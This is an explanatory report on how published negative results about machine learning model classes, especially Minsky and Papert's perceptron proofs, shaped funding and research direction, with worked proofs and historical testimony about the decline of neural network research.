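# How published negative results about a model class shape funding, attention and research direction in machine learning

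## What counts as a negative result about a model class?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples. A negative result about a model class is a published proof, experiment or review that concludes that a whole family of these programs fails at some task. The best known are the proofs about perceptrons, an early type of neural network, that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published in 1969. Recent ones concern large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots. According to popular histories of AI, several of these results drove money and people out of a line of research, though historians dispute some of these claims.

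Researchers also use "negative result" more narrowly. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply it to experiments that fail to show that a method predicts better than existing ones. Most of these experiments test a new method, and few are published. Journals and conferences more readily publish papers that expose a weakness in an established method, such as a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others on why recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, are hard to train. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) extends the term to limitations and flaws of models, datasets and scores. This report covers weaknesses in a whole class of models, whether or not researchers found them by experiment.

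### Models, classes and training

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the basic terms with the example of predicting from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Each papaya is a point on a chart, with colour on one axis and softness on the other. A simple rule draws a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes and predicts "tasty" for every papaya inside it. Four numbers define the rectangle, a lower and an upper limit for each axis. All such rectangles together form a model class, a family of models that share a form and differ only in their adjustable numbers. Training means choosing the model in the class that makes the fewest errors on a set of examples, here papayas that someone has already tasted.

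The designer picks the class before looking at the data. A narrow class gives some protection against overfitting, in which the chosen rule matches accidents of the sample and then fails on new fruit. But a narrow class may leave out the right rule.

A neural network is a model made of small units. Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a network of three units in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. Two of them receive all the inputs, which are 0s and 1s. Each multiplies the inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum passes a threshold and −1 if it does not. The third unit does the same with their outputs to produce the network's answer. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the first two units form a hidden layer because they sit between the input and the output. A perceptron has no hidden layer to train. It adds up weighted yes-or-no features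 of the input and compares the sum with a threshold.

In symbolic AI, the rival approach, programmers write explicit rules and the computer applies them. A papaya program in this style might contain the rule "if the skin is orange and the fruit yields to the thumb, predict tasty". Symbolic AI had the more eminent backers for decades. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were AI specialists, including Minsky, and all four favoured the symbolic approach, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM.

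### Four kinds of negative result

An expressivity proof, such as the perceptron proofs of 1969, shows that no setting of a model's adjustable numbers represents the right answer. Suppose a model predicts that a papaya tastes good if it falls inside a rectangle on a plot of colour against softness, and that papayas of a certain colour taste good when firm and when very soft, but not in between. Any rectangle that contains both a firm papaya and a very soft one of that colour also contains everything between them, so every rectangle gets some fruit wrong, however many papayas anyone tastes.

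Learnability and hardness proofs address a different problem, that training may be unable to find a good model even if the class contains one. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's standard definition, a class is learnable if some algorithm, given enough random examples, returns a rule with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution of examples and every labelling that some member of the class gets right. The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. Rectangles are learnable. A learner can choose the smallest rectangle around all the tasty papayas in the sample, and a sample of 4 ln(4/δ)/ε papayas is enough, which comes to 176 for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. The class of all rules that label some finite list of papayas tasty and everything else not tasty is not learnable. A learner can pick the rule that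 lists exactly the tasty papayas in the sample, which makes no errors on the sample but gives no information about which other papayas are tasty.

Even when there is enough data, training may take too much computation. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds let their three-unit network fit a given set of training examples. As with the travelling-salesman problem, no known method for deciding this stays fast as the problem grows. Their proof uses set splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete, in which objects must be divided into two groups so that none of certain listed subsets falls entirely into one group. Blum and Rivest showed how to turn every set-splitting problem into a set of training examples that the network can fit if and only if the problem has a solution. A fast training method that never failed would therefore solve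 every set-splitting problem quickly.

Researchers can report a negative result without proving a theorem, by training models of the class, testing them and finding that they fail. For example, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which transformers, the networks behind most current LLMs, failed to learn parity on strings of between 2 and 50 symbols. Parity is the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

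Expert reviews are the loosest of the four kinds of negative result. A panel or a single eminent scientist judges a field's progress and prospects, usually at the request of the field's funders. In 1966 the ALPAC committee, sponsored by the American government, delivered a damning report on machine translation. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a similarly critical report on British AI. A review can draw on proofs and experiments, but its conclusion is a judgement about what is worth funding.

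### Why scope matters

Every negative result has a scope: the exact models, tasks and conditions it covers. The proof about papayas covers only single rectangles. A rule made of two rectangles can put one around the firm fruit and one around the very soft fruit, which removes the difficulty, although the proof remains correct. This kind of change to the model, the data or the training is called a repair.

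A proof that no model in a class is expressive enough to do a task also applies to every smaller class within it, but doesn't by itself show whether a model in a larger class could do the task.

A larger model class can be easier to train than a smaller one. Blum and Rivest also considered a version of their network whose output unit responds to whether the two hidden units disagree. Training it is NP-complete as well, at least when inputs can take three values. Yet a perceptron that receives the original inputs plus the product of every pair of them can fit any set of examples that this network can fit, and linear programming trains it in reasonable time. Blum and Rivest's theorem concerns the worst case, and they wrote that a different network or input encoding might make a hard training problem easy.

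Whether a transformer can recognise parity depends on details that a summary would leave out. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer cannot recognise parity if each position draws information only from the single position with the highest score. Two years later, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that does recognise it, by spreading attention over all positions and using a position signal that alternates between +1 and −1. Both results are correct, and they concern different kinds of transformer. Neither settles what happens in training, because a training procedure may not find suitable weights even if they exist. Strobl and colleagues treat expressivity only as a precondition for trainability.

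A negative result can also depend on whether the model may write out intermediate steps before it answers. A transformer that can do this is far more powerful than one that must answer at once. With enough steps, it can simulate a Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a general-purpose computer. Strobl and colleagues list ten ways transformers vary that could each change a theoretical claim, including numerical precision and how the model encodes position. Some impossibility claims also rest on conjectures. For instance, the claim that transformers of limited precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions without intermediate steps assumes that two classes of computational problems differ, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

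Experiments and reviews also have a scope, though their authors seldom state it as exactly. A failed experiment covers the models its authors trained, with the data and computing power available at the time, and a review covers the work its author considered.

### From paper to consequence

A negative result goes through several steps before it changes what a field does. Researchers publish the result, along with the conditions under which it holds. Other people then summarise it in lectures, textbooks, grant reviews and the press, mostly for readers who will never check the original. These summaries lead to a verdict on the approach as a whole. Finally, funders decide what to pay for, reviewers decide what to accept, and students decide what to work on.

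Each step from result to decision can fail. The result may contain an error, or the experimenters may have trained their models badly. A summary may drop the conditions, so that "no single rectangle captures this pattern" becomes "rectangles do not work for papayas". People may extend a verdict to models that the result never covered, including repaired versions that nobody has tried yet. Decision-makers may act for other reasons, such as a smaller budget or a more attractive alternative, and mention the result only afterwards or not at all. They may also ignore a sound result that should have changed their minds.

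People can act on a verdict without believing it. Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers of machine learning papers treat a gain in predictive performance as a proxy for worth, so researchers who have to publish regularly choose projects unlikely to come out negative. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how often this happens. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could shrink a field even if many of its members privately thought the verdict too harsh.

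### Measuring funding, attention and direction

Funding means the grants and contracts that support work on a model class each year. Historians and economists measure attention by counting researchers, members of societies, conference attendance, papers and citations. Research direction shows in the topics of new papers and in what newcomers to a field choose to work on first.

These measures can diverge. Many accounts describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest. The column in Communications of the ACM checked this against membership figures for SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The column acknowledges that a few famous laboratories may have suffered in those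 years. Funding for leading laboratories can shrink while the number of people interested in AI rises, so whether AI declined depends on which is measured. Neural network research could also have declined while AI as a whole grew, so figures for the whole field reveal little about it.

Paper counts need similar care. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLLMs* that by early 2025 more than 30% of papers on LLMs dealt with the models' limitations. To check their automatic classifier, they had people read 445 abstracts. Of the 277 that mentioned a limitation, 169 did so only briefly, for example to justify a new method, and 46 made limitations a major or the sole focus. A high count may reflect a habit of opening with a problem before offering a fix. Citation counts are also hard to interpret, because authors cite papers to dispute them as well as to rely on them.

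### What would show that a result caused a decline

A field may shrink after a negative result for unrelated reasons. To judge whether the result caused the decline, it helps to look at when the decline happened, how similar fields that the result did not apply to fared, and what reasons decision-makers gave.

The cleanest model for the first two comes from biomedicine. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, studied how the retraction of a paper affects related research. For more than 1,100 retractions, they identified about 60,000 earlier articles on closely related topics and compared them with 110,000 control articles from the same journals and years. After a retraction, citations to the related articles fell by about 6% relative to the controls. There was no visible gap in the years before the retraction, which makes it unlikely that the fields were already in decline,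 and the gap widened afterwards with no sign of recovery. The number of new papers in the affected fields also fell relative to control fields, and funding from the National Institutes of Health fell more sharply still. Retractions that left the science intact, such as those where a publisher had printed an article twice, had no measurable negative effect on related research. This suggests that doubt about the findings caused the declines, rather than the retraction itself.

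The size of the effect that Azoulay and colleagues measured for retractions does not transfer to machine learning. A retraction withdraws a claim, often amid accusations of fraud, and they found no average decline in citations where there was no sign of deception. A proof about perceptrons involves no such accusation. The study's design is also harder to reproduce, because AI has a handful of cases rather than a thousand. The best available comparisons are rough, such as other fields with the same sponsor or the same field in another country.

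Without a comparison, the timing of a funding cut can mislead. Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, and in the same year Congress barred ARPA, the defence agency that paid for most American AI research, from funding work without a direct military purpose. Either could have caused a fall in American AI funding after 1973. If ARPA's spending on basic research in other subjects fell just as much, the report would account for little of the fall. The wish to cut funding can also come before the negative result. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, the British research council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh.

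Decision-makers' own statements can settle questions that the numbers leave open. The most useful are programme managers' memos, referees' reports and rejection letters from the time. These still need some caution, because an official who wants to cut a programme for other reasons has a motive to cite a scientific one. Memoirs are weaker evidence because the researchers most likely to write them, and to give the keynote lectures that shape how people remember the field, worked at the few prominent laboratories that depended most on ARPA's money and would have felt any cut first.

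## What did Minsky and Papert prove about perceptrons?

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, proposed the perceptron in 1958 as a machine that learns to recognise patterns and as a simple model of the brain. He later proved a convergence theorem: if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every training pattern, his training procedure finds such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied when such a setting exists, which the theorem leaves open. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) contains most of the central proofs, and their book *Perceptrons* (1969) develops the theory at length.

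### Features and order

The input is a black-and-white picture on a grid of points, which Minsky and Papert called the retina. A figure X is the set of black points. A feature φ is a yes-or-no test of the figure, with the value 1 or 0, such as "these two points are both black". The perceptron outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold θ:

w₁φ₁(X) + w₂φ₂(X) + … + wₘφₘ(X) > θ

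Training adjusts the weights and the threshold, while the features stay fixed.

A perceptron can compute any yes-or-no property of figures if any feature is allowed, because one feature could be the property itself. Minsky and Papert also proved that it can do this with one feature for each possible set of points, equal to 1 when all the points in the set are black. But a grid of 400 points has 2⁴⁰⁰ such sets, a number with 121 digits. So they asked what a perceptron can compute when each feature depends on only a small part of the picture.

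Their main measure of "small" is order. The order of a property is the smallest number k for which some perceptron can compute the property from features that each depend on at most k points. "More than ten points are black" has order 1, since a perceptron can give every point a weight of 1 and use a threshold of 10. "Exactly ten points are black" has order 2. If each black point adds 19 to the sum and each pair of black points subtracts 2, a figure with n black points scores 20n − n². This is 100 when n is 10 and at most 99 otherwise, so a threshold of 99 works. Convexity has order at most 3, because a perceptron can test for it with features that each check whether a white point lies midway between two black points.

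### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a perceptron of order 1 computes it, with weights a and b. Each of the four possible inputs imposes a condition:

- Neither input is 1: 0 ≤ θ
- Only x₁ is 1: a > θ
- Only x₂ is 1: b > θ
- Both inputs are 1: a + b ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so a + b > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all the conditions.

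In 1967 Minsky and Papert worked through the negation of exclusive-or, the function that equals 1 when its two inputs agree. They called the example almost trivial and used it to introduce a method for harder problems. Exclusive-or is more prominent in the standard history of neural networks, which *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) summarises and disputes.

A hidden layer of two units solves the problem. The first unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0, and the second outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is positive.

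| x₁ | x₂ | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This network is the two-input case of a formula that Minsky and Papert published in the 1967 paper, two years before the book appeared. For N inputs, the formula uses N hidden units with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. The result is 1 whenever an odd number of inputs are 1, so the formula overcomes the limitation shown by the book's best-known example.

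### Parity

Parity here means whether the number of black points is odd, and it extends exclusive-or to any number of points. Minsky and Papert proved that parity has order N on a grid of N points, so a perceptron that computes it needs at least one feature that depends on every point.

The proof starts by supposing that a perceptron computes parity with features that each depend on at most K points. An earlier theorem in the paper shows that the perceptron can be rewritten so that each feature equals 1 when all the points in some set of at most K are black, and 0 otherwise. Shuffling the points of a figure does not change how many are black, so the perceptron must give the same answer for every shuffled version. The proof then adds up the perceptron's weighted sums, less the threshold, over all possible shuffles. For any one figure, these numbers are either all positive or all zero or less,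 so their total still separates odd figures from even ones. In this total, features that depend on the same number of points have the same weight, because the shuffling has moved each of them into every position equally often.

After this averaging, only the number n of black points matters. A figure with n black points contains n single points, n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, and so on. The number of sets of size j is a polynomial of degree j in n, so the total is a polynomial in n of degree at most K. This total must be zero or less when n is 0, positive when n is 1, zero or less when n is 2, and so on up to N. It therefore changes sign N times, and a polynomial of degree K can change sign at most K times, so K must be at least N. For two points and features of order 1, the polynomial is a straight line, which can't rise above zero and then come back down.

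According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had a 20-by-20 grid of points and 512 feature units, each with at most 40 incoming connections. To compute parity on that grid, a machine of this design would need at least one unit with 400 connections.

Even a perceptron with every possible feature of this simple kind needs very large weights to tell figures with an odd number of points from those with an even number. One solution gives a weight of 1 to single points, −2 to pairs, 4 to triples, −8 to sets of four, and so on. Minsky and Papert showed that any reliable solution needs growth of this kind. If the sum has to be above 2 for odd figures and below 0 for even ones, then on a grid of only 20 points the feature that covers the whole grid needs a weight of more than a million in absolute value. Training builds up weights through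 repeated small corrections, so the number of examples needed also grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem still guarantees that training will finish after a finite number of corrections, but that number may be too large to reach in practice.

### Connectedness

A figure is connected if a path through adjacent black points links any two of its black points. This property matters more for vision than parity does, since it bears on whether a picture shows one object or two. Minsky and Papert proved two theorems about connectedness, each with a different limit on the features.

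Each feature of a diameter-limited perceptron depends only on points within a small circle of fixed diameter. Minsky and Papert used four figures to show that no such perceptron can recognise whether a figure is connected. Each figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links join the middle bar to the same bar, the remaining bar is a separate piece. If one link goes up and the other down, all three bars form a single piece. The bars are several diameters long, so no feature covers both ends.

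When both links are up, the figure is in two pieces, so the perceptron's sum S must be no greater than θ. Moving the left link down affects only features near the left end and changes the sum by a. The figure is now connected, so S + a must exceed θ, and a must be positive. Likewise, moving only the right link changes the sum by a positive amount b. If both links move, the sum becomes S + a + b, because no feature depends on both links. This sum also exceeds θ, but the figure is in two pieces again, so the perceptron wrongly classifies it as connected. For example, if θ is 0, S is −1, and a and b are both 2, the final sum is 3.

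The arithmetic is the same as for exclusive-or, with the two links in place of the two inputs. The same arithmetic shows that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot pick out the pictures that contain exactly one black point. Yet Minsky and Papert found that such a perceptron can recognise triangles, with the single error of accepting a blank picture. It does this by counting corners and rejecting any picture that contains a loose line end or other stray detail.

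The other theorem lets a feature use points anywhere in the picture, but no more than K of them. If a grid has 2m + 1 rows and every odd-numbered row is completely black, the figure is connected exactly when each of the m even rows has at least one black point. Shuffling the points within an even row doesn't change whether the figure is connected, so the averaging method works again and gives a polynomial of degree at most K in the numbers of black points in the even rows. Minsky and Papert set these numbers to (t − 1)², (t − 3)², …, (t − 2m + 1)². As t runs through the whole numbers from 0 to 2m, the figure is disconnected when t is odd, because one even row is empty, and connected when t is even. The polynomial must therefore change sign 2m times. Its degree in t is at most 2K, so K is at least m.

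A larger grid has room for more rows, so no fixed order is enough for every grid. In a note added to the paper before printing, Minsky and Papert reported that the order grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of points. The book's example is a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join up. Any perceptron that recognises connectedness on this grid needs features that each depend on many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert observed that features of that size are no longer local in any useful sense.

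Minsky and Papert wrote that a perceptron whose features suit a low-order task has a good chance of improving with training. They objected to giving a high-order task to a machine whose builders had chosen its features at random, but they did not conclude that perceptrons were useless.

### Do serial programs find these tasks easy?

Minsky and Papert also compared perceptrons with ordinary computer programs, which work one step at a time. In a passage near the end of the book, quoted by Olazaran, they wrote that quite simple algorithms handle all the patterns they had discussed.

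A program can easily compute parity by going through the points in turn and flipping a single bit whenever it finds a black one. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert described a program that scans the picture line by line. Whenever it reaches the edge of a black region, it follows that edge round. If it returns to where it started without passing any point from earlier in the scan, it has found a new piece, and the figure is disconnected. The program stores only two positions, which takes about 40 bits for a picture of a million points, and it examines no point more than three times. It assumes that figures have regular outlines and don't touch the border of the picture, but these are mild conditions.

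The claim holds, but the comparison is uneven. Somebody who already understood connectedness wrote the program, whereas a perceptron was supposed to learn its task from examples. A short program may exist and still be hard for a machine to discover. The program also needs at least one step for every point, while a perceptron can compute all its features at once.

Parity is even weaker evidence for serial computing. Perceptrons can't compute it because they have no hidden layer and only small features. Minsky and Papert suggested that they fail on parity, as on connectedness, because it is inherently serial, but a formula a few pages later in the same paper uses N hidden units to compute parity in two parallel steps.

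### What Rosenblatt had conceded and how Block replied

Perceptron researchers already knew much of this. Rosenblatt had openly admitted the limits of single-layer perceptrons before the book came out, and Olazaran describes his insistence on the problem of connectedness as almost repetitive. By 1961, researchers also knew that a hidden layer would overcome some of the limits, but they had no way to train it with guarantees like those for a single layer.

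Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons have limits and measured those limits. They showed that neither a larger machine nor a better choice of small features will overcome a perceptron's difficulty with connectedness. The problem gets worse on larger grids, and the proofs cover every possible choice of features below the required size.

David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt on the perceptron, reviewed Minsky and Papert's book in 1970. He admired the mathematics but complained that the book deals with "a severely limited class of machines" and that its title is "seriously misleading" to a newcomer, as quoted in the blog post *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017). Rosenblatt's 1962 book had described perceptrons with more layers, feedback loops, and connections to other perceptrons.

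More broadly, Block argued that Rosenblatt's group had studied the simple perceptron as a first step. In the passages Olazaran reproduces, Block granted that no existing perceptron could compete with a mouse. The convergence theorem had encouraged the group because it showed that even the simplest adaptive network could improve, which suggested that more complicated ones might do something interesting. Block wrote that the group regarded the simple perceptron as "a temporary handhold" and that Minsky and Papert had mistaken it for "the final structure".

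This is a fair description of the theorems' scope. As a defence of the research programme, it depended on future progress, because the more complicated machines still could not be trained well. Bernard Widrow, who led neural network research at Stanford, made a similar argument. He told Olazaran some twenty years later that the book was good mathematics but largely irrelevant, because his group was already working with far more sophisticated networks. The proofs did not cover those networks, but this does not show that they worked well.

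Block also argued that people, like perceptrons, are bad at judging parity and connectedness. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or even number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two intricate patterns, one connected and the other not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. Since Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, Block saw no reason for him to want a machine that surpassed it.

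Block's reply has some force if the perceptron is meant as a model of the brain, but much less if it is meant as a practical device for recognising patterns. Its supporters promoted it as both. Olazaran notes that they tended to appeal to the brain when their machines ran into difficulty and to forget about it when the machines did well. Block's examples are also unusually hard. People can easily see whether three bars with two links form one piece or two, but a diameter-limited perceptron fails even on those figures. People can also settle the harder cases by counting dots or tracing a line with a finger. These are serial procedures, which fits Minsky and Papert's view of connectedness better than Block's.

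### The judgement about multilayer networks

Minsky and Papert gave an opinion about networks with hidden layers. Near the end of the book, in a passage that Olazaran quotes in full, they listed the attractions of the perceptron: its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a form of parallel computation. They saw no reason to suppose that any of these would carry over to a version with many layers, and reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called explaining or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem. Olazaran regards these qualifications as an insurance policy against later discoveries. Whatever their motive, they mean that the passage cannot be cited as a proof.

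The 1967 paper explains why the proofs do not extend to networks with a hidden layer. Each hidden unit may depend on every point in the picture, so the idea of order no longer applies. Minsky and Papert also could not find a way to average over shuffles of the weights inside the hidden units. They admitted that they did not understand these machines very well.

In Minsky and Papert's own examples, adding a hidden layer solved parity and a problem about three regions of the picture, A, B and C. "A has more black points than C" and "B has more black points than C" are each properties of order 1, but the order of the property that both are true grows without limit as the regions get larger. With a hidden layer, one unit can make each comparison and the output unit can check that both hold. Minsky and Papert were nevertheless "quite certain" that the deeper geometric properties would remain beyond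 such networks. For connectedness, they conjectured that the number of hidden units would have to approach the number of closed curves that can be drawn on the grid, which quickly becomes enormous as the grid grows.

The 1967 conjecture is about expressivity, or how large a network must be before some setting of its weights can recognise connectedness. The 1969 judgement appears in a passage about learning theorems, although Berkeley reads it as a prediction that multilayer networks would have limitations similar to those of perceptrons. Either claim could be true without the other, since a network that can represent a property may still be impossible to train. Backpropagation, which later made it practical to train hidden layers, is evidence against the pessimism about learning but does not settle the conjecture about size.

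The book's tone made it easy to miss which claims were proved. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert dismissed most writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". They also reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, that the results were generally disappointing, and that larger machines and longer running times seldom improved them much. No theorem depends on these remarks, but readers could easily take them and the proofs together as a verdict on neural networks. Papert (1988) acknowledged that people had read the book as proof that the neural network approach to modelling the mind was dead. He wrote that he and Minsky had really demonstrated "something much less than this", namely serious limitations of one-layer perceptrons.

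## Did the proof end research on neural networks?

Historians agree that American research on neural networks shrank, but they disagree about when and why. In most popular histories, the proof ended the research. In a typical version from 1988, which Olazaran quotes and disputes, Rosenblatt oversold the perceptron, Minsky and Papert exposed its limits, and an "almost total shift in research funding" from neural networks to symbolic AI followed.

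In 1989 Olazaran, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, travelled to the United States to interview researchers and funding officials who had worked on neural networks in the 1960s. They were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, after neural networks had come back into fashion and the reputation of *Perceptrons* had suffered. Rosenblatt and Block, who defended the perceptron longest, had both died. The interviews are still the best evidence about motives, and they don't fit well with the popular account that the proof ended research on neural networks.

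### Testimony that the book was responsible

In a 1981 New Yorker profile by Jeremy Bernstein, Minsky estimated that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, and added that "our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too good because he and Papert had spent a year too long on it and proved all the easy conjectures. That left nothing for students to do, he said, and ten years passed without another significant paper.

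Minsky described a mathematical topic with no easy problems left, whereas in the popular account the book persuaded people that neural networks were hopeless. His account could explain why theorists stopped writing about single-layer perceptrons, but not why engineers stopped building larger networks, about which the book proved almost nothing. His figures are also imprecise. The book mentions perhaps a hundred groups working on perceptrons, while Minsky told Olazaran that there may have been thousands of projects. Several papers from the 1970s also became standard references on neural networks.

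The funding agency's own account may be weaker evidence than it looks. In a 1988 study of neural networks, DARPA (formerly ARPA) wrote that after Minsky and Papert's critique it had "largely abandoned" such research for symbolic processing, which seemed more promising. But Bernard Widrow, whose Stanford group had built neural networks in the 1960s, directed the study, and its technical consultants included Stephen Grossberg, another neural network researcher with a grievance against the book. The study also led to a proposal for a large new programme, which a story of premature abandonment helped to justify. It's also unclear how much neural network research ARPA had to abandon, because it had backed symbolic AI since the early 1960s and Rosenblatt never managed to get its money.

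Grossberg had seen the hostility as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1967 to 1975. He wrote in 1989 that Minsky and Papert had drawn conclusions about the whole field from one line of work and had promoted them. He recalled their "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his own discoveries. His testimony is good evidence that the two men discouraged neural network research after the book came out. But they had the most influence at MIT, so his experience may not have been typical. He also kept working on neural networks throughout.

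David Marr, a British neuroscientist, published network theories of the brain between 1969 and 1971, and later became a leading figure in machine vision, which then belonged to symbolic AI. Olazaran treats the move as a sign that neural networks had lost the argument. In 1982 Marr gave a different reason, writing that he had concluded in the early 1970s that describing what neurons do doesn't explain what task perception carries out or how any machine could do it. The passage does not mention perceptrons or Minsky and Papert's book. Someone could reach that view without having read their theorems, so Marr's career shows that a talented researcher left neural networks but gives little evidence of why.

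### Two of the three main groups had already left

Before 1969 the main American neural network projects were Rosenblatt's at Cornell, Widrow's at Stanford University, and one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Widrow's group and the SRI group had moved to other work by about 1966.

Widrow's group had tried hard to train networks with a hidden layer. In 1962 he described a procedure for a network with two layers of adjustable weights. When the network gave a wrong answer, the procedure started with the first layer, changing as few units as possible and choosing those that needed the smallest adjustment. It altered the second layer only if no combination of first-layer changes corrected the answer. Widrow reported success with three units in the first layer and one in the second. But he had no guarantee that the procedure would work on larger networks, and his group never found a general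 rule. He told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried", and he thought this failure, if anything, was why he stopped.

Widrow also had more promising work outside neural networks. His group trained single-layer networks with a rule called least mean squares, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error. The group found that the same rule could make a radio antenna tune out interference automatically. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to send data faster through modems. He dated his move away from neural networks to about 1965, when his student Marcian Hoff, who had devised the rule with him, left Stanford. When Widrow later read *Perceptrons*, he saw no reason to return to neural networks to answer it.

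The SRI group ran into the same obstacle with its own machine, Minos. Nils Nilsson, a leading member, wrote in 1965 that no efficient method existed for training all of a network's layers together. Charles Rosen, who led the work, recalled that improvements were getting harder to make and that the research money was running out. Several members of the group had been impressed by work at MIT on programs that turned photographs of blocks into line drawings. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language LISP, and set out to use symbolic methods to build a mobile robot called Shakey. Peter Hart, who joined in 1966, found that the group already thought more about computer programs than about networks. In his view, the neural network approach had "intellectually run out of esteem" by the late 1960s.

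The SRI group's experience also shows that some funders doubted perceptrons before the book came out. Rosen said it took him between a year and a half and two years to sell the robot project to ARPA, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew that his group had worked on them. This work counted against the group even though it wanted to give up neural networks.

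### Rosenblatt's funding

Rosenblatt continued his research, and in his last years he was working on a perceptron called Tobermory, after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. He wanted it to see and hear a mouse run across the room and say aloud what it was. The equipment filled a large room at Cornell.

Rosenblatt's main sponsor, and possibly his only one for perceptrons, was the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). Marvin Denicoff, then an ONR official, recalled that ONR gave sums of about $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt wanted to build large machines and needed money on ARPA's scale. Denicoff told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to raise more well before *Perceptrons* appeared, adding "that I know for a fact". Rosenblatt had also failed to get the money from the National Science Foundation.

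Denicoff said the reason was that Rosenblatt was doing traditional science and could not promise a large practical return. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the perceptron at ONR in its early years, said that Rosenblatt's device had worked in a simple way, but researchers were losing interest because it did not seem to lead anywhere. He added that the electronics of the time could not have supported the machine Rosenblatt wanted, and he thought building a large one would have been pointless. Neither man blamed the book in the passages that Olazaran reproduces, although both had an interest in showing that their office had judged well.

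Funding for American science was also getting tighter. It had grown at record rates after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, but the growth slowed sharply from about 1965. Then, before the 1973 restriction on ARPA, the Mansfield amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research funded by the armed services and ARPA to be directly relevant to a military need. These changes came at a bad time for a project that had trouble promising practical results.

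Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. At a tribute that month, Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's division of biological sciences, called him a victim of the amendment. O'Brien said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants only a few years earlier, and then the money "melted like summer snow".

That figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's. Rosenblatt had other projects, including experiments on whether memories could pass from one rat to another and a search for planets around other stars, so O'Brien may have been adding up grants for all of them. He was also speaking at a memorial, where people don't expect precise budget figures. If O'Brien was right about the timing, Rosenblatt lost much of his support at almost the same time as *Perceptrons* came out. We can't separate the effect of the book from that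 of the amendment by the dates alone, but neither can explain why Rosenblatt failed to get larger grants earlier in the decade.

### The critique circulated before the book

Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to the departures that preceded their book, because their arguments were circulating before it was published. Minsky had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. In a widely read 1961 survey of AI, he wrote that perceptrons with simple random connections could probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts. Papert joined him at MIT in 1963, and they soon began the work that became the book. Olazaran found from his interviews that their arguments were well known by the mid-1960s. Minsky had also advised the SRI group a couple of times, and Rosen recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

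Minsky and Papert wanted to influence funding. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research". He wrote that part of their drive came from seeing money and effort wasted on misleading attempts to put networks to practical use. Minsky told Olazaran that in the mid-1960s researchers were asking for money to build bigger machines that did not seem to be getting anywhere. According to Bernstein's profile, Minsky saw exposing the perceptron's limits as a kind of social service to AI.

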